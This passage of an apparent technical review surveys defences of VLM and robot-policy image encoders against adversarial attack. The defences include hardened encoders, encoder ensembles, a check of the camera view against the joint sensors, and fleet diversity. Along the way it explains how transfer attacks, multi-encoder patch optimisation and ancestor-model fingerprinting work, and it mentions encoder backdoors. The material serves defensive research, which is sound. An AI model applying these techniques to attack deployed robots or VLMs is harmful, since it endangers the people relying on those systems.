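The new encoder learns to give an altered image almost the same features that the original encoder gives the unaltered image. Since the alteration δ can be zero, its features must also stay close to the original encoder's on ordinary images. A developer can therefore swap it into a finished VLM without retraining the projector or the language model. This works for LLaVA models with a frozen CLIP encoder. A robust version of the public SigLIP would fit π0 less well, because π0's encoder has already changed from the public version.

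Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become to small changes in a picture. Suppose CLIP's features for two almost identical pictures are 10 units apart. An encoder that ignores the difference gives both pictures the same features, so its features must be at least 5 units away from CLIP's for at least one of them.

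The tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B with several encoders. The attacker had full access to the VLM and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The table gives caption scores on COCO and accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
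| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 15.0 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

Sim-CLIP, like FARE, stays close to CLIP. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders, which have no such constraint, learned from altered web images and their captions during pretraining. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain its advantage. The attack still removed more than half of its caption score.

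Developers also have to train the projector and language model to use the better encoders. Publishing such an encoder doesn't protect existing VLMs until their developers do this training.

Adversarial training of the VLM can't replace a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 when the encoder was frozen, but lowered it to 35.1 when the encoder was trained too. Robot developers usually retrain their encoders on ordinary images, so they might lose even more of the encoder's original robustness.

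### The cost in ordinary accuracy

FARE and Sim-CLIP make LLaVA clearly worse at reading text in pictures and more likely to be wrong about which objects a picture contains. On POPE, a test of these object mistakes, Malik and colleagues report scores of 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

Newer methods make CLIP itself more robust with less loss of accuracy on clean images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), ordinary CLIP classified 69.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 49–56% for earlier robust versions and 64–67% for versions made with R-Adapt. One R-Adapt version needs no training, yet its average accuracy under attack was 48.4%, about the same as TeCoA's 48.2%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead continues CLIP's original training on altered web images and their captions. With 100,000 image-caption pairs, a small CLIP model reached 56.1% accuracy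 on clean images and 35.1% under attack. The attack changed colour values by at most 1/255, so the 35.1% result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against stronger attacks.

A model that resists attacks can still fail on difficult ordinary images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including four versions of FARE and two of TeCoA. One test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that people usually recognise but older classifiers get wrong, and another used photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck to them. The robust CLIP models scored 34.2% and 31.6%, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP 2 did best overall without any adversarial training. The model groups differ in more than their training, so these results don't prove that adversarial training caused the whole gap. But a robot is likely to encounter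 confusing labels and odd viewpoints far more often than an attacker's patch.

A robust encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other models, as the attacks crafted on FARE and TeCoA showed. Hardening the image encoder leaves CLIP's text encoder exposed, which matters for image search. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains the text encoder to resist changed words, again with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

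### Fine-tuning an encoder to resist attacks

Developers who harden an encoder themselves need to preserve what it learned in pre-training. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou et al.) proposes a two-stage method for this, called Gen-AF. The first stage trains the encoder and classifier on altered images. During this stage, the encoder's weights change slowly, and an extra loss term keeps ordinary images in the same positions relative to one another in feature space. The second stage finds the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness and trains only those on ordinary images, to recover accuracy.

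The encoder has to be trained slowly. When its learning rate was a hundred times higher, the first stage reached only 24.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 77.8% at the lower rate. Pruning the encoder's weights, a simpler measure, weakened attacks only slightly, even when it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30 points.

In one comparison, Gen-AF correctly classified 68.7% of clean images and 62.3% of images altered by AdvEncoder. TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, scored 50.8% and 50.7%. Researchers disagree about whether Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.7%, while *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports a fall from 82.0% to the same 68.7%. The two papers may have started from different encoders. In the second paper's tests, one type of encoder scored 81.9% on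 this task when pretrained on CIFAR-10 but 66.1% when pretrained on ImageNet. The 82.0% may therefore belong to a CIFAR-10 encoder, which would make it an unfair baseline.

That second paper proposes ZePAD, which combines three encoders. Two are public encoders with different pretraining methods, hardened on altered images. The third is private, and the developer trains it only on ordinary images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the most confident classifier gets the most say. If classifier i gives its favourite answer a probability of mᵢ, its weight in the decision is

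$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

If three classifiers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first gets about 65% of the weight. The method relies on the private encoder being confident about ordinary images and the hardened ones being confident about altered images.

ZePAD raised average accuracy on altered photographs of house numbers from 13.1% to 87.0% across 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. It also raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 66.4% to 94.6%, but much of that gain probably comes from training a new encoder on house numbers. On STL-10, where the original encoders already did well, accuracy stayed at about 82.5% on unaltered images and rose from 52.0% to 73.1% on altered ones. The attacker in these tests used only one of the public encoders to make the altered images. The tests also used small ResNet-18 networks, as did those of Gen-AF.

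For robots, Xu and colleagues paired their EDPA attack with a defence that changes only the encoder. Let g₀ be OpenVLA's original encoder with its projector, g the hardened version, x an ordinary image and x′ the same image with a patch. The defence trains g to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|g(x')-g_0(x)\|^2$$

This is FARE's idea applied to patches, with a separate term for ordinary images. The patch changes throughout training and restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern.

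The table gives OpenVLA's average success rates in simulation. UADA and UPA are two of the older attacks by Wang and colleagues.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |

The hardened encoder made noise patches almost harmless, although they still hid the same part of the scene, so most of their earlier harm must have come from the encoder's reaction to the noise, not from the hidden pixels. Protection against real attacks was much weaker, especially on long tasks, where task success under EDPA was only 8.8%. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises the defence for matching features without stabilising the model's attention, which determines the parts of the image it uses.

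One team's hardening can also protect other policies. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hardened encoders on some robot tasks, recorded how the weights changed, and added the combined change to the encoders of policies trained for other tasks. Averaging shrinks changes that point in different directions (two changes of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71), so the method scales the average back up to restore its length. With printed patches in view of a real arm, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8% without any adversarial training of the target policies. Adding weight changes presumably works only if the encoders descend from the same weights, so here shared ancestry helps the defender.

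### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can't alter the readings from a robot's joint sensors, which measure where its arm is. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes a check that uses these readings and requires no retraining. The check calculates which squares of the image should show the arm from the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position. It then finds the squares whose features in the policy's encoder look like the arm rather than the background.

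Each square k gets a share πₖ of the total evidence for the arm, and dₖ is its distance from the nearest square where the arm should be. The mismatch is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^2}$$

If all the evidence lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch ten squares away attracts 10% of it, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 squares. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence blocks the encoder's attention to the squares that contribute most to the mismatch, a few at a time. It stops when D falls below the threshold or when it reaches a limit on blocked squares.

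The researchers measured detection by the chance that an attacked image gets a higher D than an ordinary one. For patches, this chance averaged at least 99.0% on OpenVLA and 98.6% on π0. For pictures with a second robot arm added, it averaged 97.4% and 95.0%. The best image-only detector scored 78.1% and 71.3% on those pictures, probably because a realistic arm doesn't look unusual. Changes in lighting and background had little effect on the joint-sensor check.

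The table gives average success in simulation, from 400 attempts per figure.

| Policy and attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA, seven kinds of patch | 0–5% | 61–65% |
| OpenVLA, second arm | 4% | 60% |
| π0, no attack | 92% | 92% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack patch | 21% | 89% |
| π0, UPA-RFAS patch | 76% | 92% |
| π0, EDPA patch | 82% | 92% |
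| π0, second arm | 45% | 83% |

On a real robot arm running OpenVLA, an adversarial patch cut successful trials from 19 of 20 to 5 of 20. With the defence on, the check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed 16 of them.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One version of the patch had to leave the arm's features intact, and another had to keep D low. In both cases, a weak constraint left the attack easy to detect, while a strong one made the patch about as harmless as random noise. The researchers ran these tests only with adapted versions of UADA against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite.

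The researchers acknowledge that the check can also miss an attack that changes how the policy perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm. Liu and colleagues' patch, which sits beneath the object to be moved, may be such an attack, but the tests of the defence did not include it.

Operators of VLMs can add random noise to each image before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The defence still worked when the attacker prepared for noise by optimising the image over many noisy copies, but it failed when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

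Noise and similar processing were less effective defenses in Zhou and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. AdvEncoder still changed the classifier's answer for more than 40% of images at the harshest settings of the 19 kinds of processing they tried. A universal pattern like AdvEncoder's may have to be more robust than one made for a single image.

### Several encoders in one agent

Combining encoders inside one agent doesn't provide a reliable backup, because the language model receives features from all of them, and bad features from one can spoil the result. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024), a strong attack on DINOv2 alone compromised a VLM even though its other encoder received a clean image. OpenVLA's two encoders don't protect it either.

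Combining a robust encoder with a weaker one can make an agent more vulnerable to attack. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports a score of 93.2 under attack with a large robust encoder alone, but 64.8 after adding FARE, a weaker encoder. The attack worked through the whole VLM, so it could target both encoders at once. ZePAD partly avoids this problem because each of its encoders produces a separate answer. A robot could similarly run two complete policies and stop when they disagree, but it would need more computing power and would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

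### Different encoders across a fleet

An operator could instead give different encoders to different robots. How much this helps depends on how similarly the networks respond to changes in an image. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) proposes measuring this with gradients, which point in the direction that raises a network's loss fastest. Let g_s and g_v be the gradients of the surrogate and the victim. If the attacker changes the image by a small distance ε along g_s, the victim's loss rises by about

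$$\varepsilon\,\|g_v\|\cos(g_s,g_v)$$

If the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the victim's is 0.2, the attack has about a fifth of the effect it would have with the victim's own gradient. This is a reason to use diverse encoders, since different architectures and training settings should make gradients less alike, according to the same paper.

But suppose the attacker has both networks and their gradients are at right angles. A step halfway between the two directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it has 71% of the full effect on both networks. With four such networks, a combined step has 50% of the full effect on each. Diversity therefore weakens a combined attack only slowly, and attackers can download all the public encoders.

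In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the defender of a commercial malware detector replaced a public model with a copy retrained from different random weights. Attacks made on the public model succeeded less often against the copy but remained effective, and attackers improved them by training extra surrogate models. Extra surrogates also strengthened X-Transfer's attack on CLIP-type encoders.

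Choosing different encoders doesn't ensure that they have different weaknesses, so some researchers train models for that purpose:

- *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) tries to shrink the set of changes that fool several models at once.
- *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reduced transfer between small image classifiers.
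- *DVERGE* (2020) makes models rely on different fragile features, so that they can keep the accuracy those features provide.
- *What's in the box?!* (2021) deploys such models one at a time, so that the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. Attacks transferred less between them than between adversarially trained models.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to edit finished copies of one model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) adds different artificial weak spots to each copy, so an attacker who searches one copy for a weakness tends to find one that the others lack. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) instead trains a series of replacements, each of which has to resist attacks built from all the earlier versions.

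These methods protect a model that the attacker doesn't have, so they would suit private variants of a public encoder better than a choice among CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2.

A diverse fleet is no safer than a uniform one against an attacker who needs to fool only one robot. Participants in Birman and Schneider's workshop made the same point about software.

### Hiding the ancestor model

A developer could keep the name of the ancestor model secret, but outsiders may be able to work it out. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) shows how to do this for an image classifier using only the labels it returns. For each candidate ancestor, the attack creates pairs of images that look different but get similar features from the candidate. If the classifier keeps giving both images in a pair the same label, it probably descends from that candidate. If an unrelated classifier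 would do so for one pair in ten, five matches in a row would happen by chance once in 100,000 tries. The method also works after fine-tuning.

VLMs are harder to identify. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods for language models use only text, while a VLM's behaviour also depends on its encoder and projector. Identification is easier for someone who can obtain the encoder's features. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares encoders by their features and gives a pair from the same family a higher similarity score than an unrelated pair 92% of the time. However, an attack that works on one encoder may not work on another from the same family.

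Keeping an agent's encoder secret may not stop an attacker. Only a few encoders are popular, so an attacker can make an image for each one and try them in turn, or optimise one image against all of them. Secrecy would make this slower, especially for robots, where each attempt may require a new printed patch. But it would also prevent an operator from finding out whether a robot and its backup use the same encoder. Developers could keep some of the benefit of secrecy by telling only customers and safety inspectors.

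### One strong encoder or several weaker ones?

Within a single agent, the evidence favours using one strong encoder, because adding a weaker one made the agent less resistant to attack. Whether a robot and its backup should share an encoder depends on the attacker.

Suppose two robots run identical policies on the same hardened encoder, and an adversarial patch makes both fail on the same 30% of tasks. If they instead had different, weaker encoders, a patch optimised against one might make its robot fail on 90% of tasks and the other on 30%. They would then fail together on at most 30% of tasks, or 27% if the failures were independent, so the two arrangements would be about equally safe against joint failure. But if the attacker optimised the patch against both encoders and each robot failed on 80% of tasks, they would fail together on at least 60%, and the single hardened encoder would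 clearly be better.

Encoder diversity is more valuable against problems that hardening doesn't address. A backdoor planted in the hardened encoder, or a faulty update to it, could stop both robots at once, while a backup with a different encoder would probably keep working.

An operator with enough money could use two encoders that different teams have hardened separately. The benefit might be smaller than expected, because adversarially trained classifiers share more weaknesses with each other than ordinary ones do. To measure it, researchers would need to optimise a single adversarial patch against both encoders and count how often two robots, each running one of the encoders, fail on the same task.
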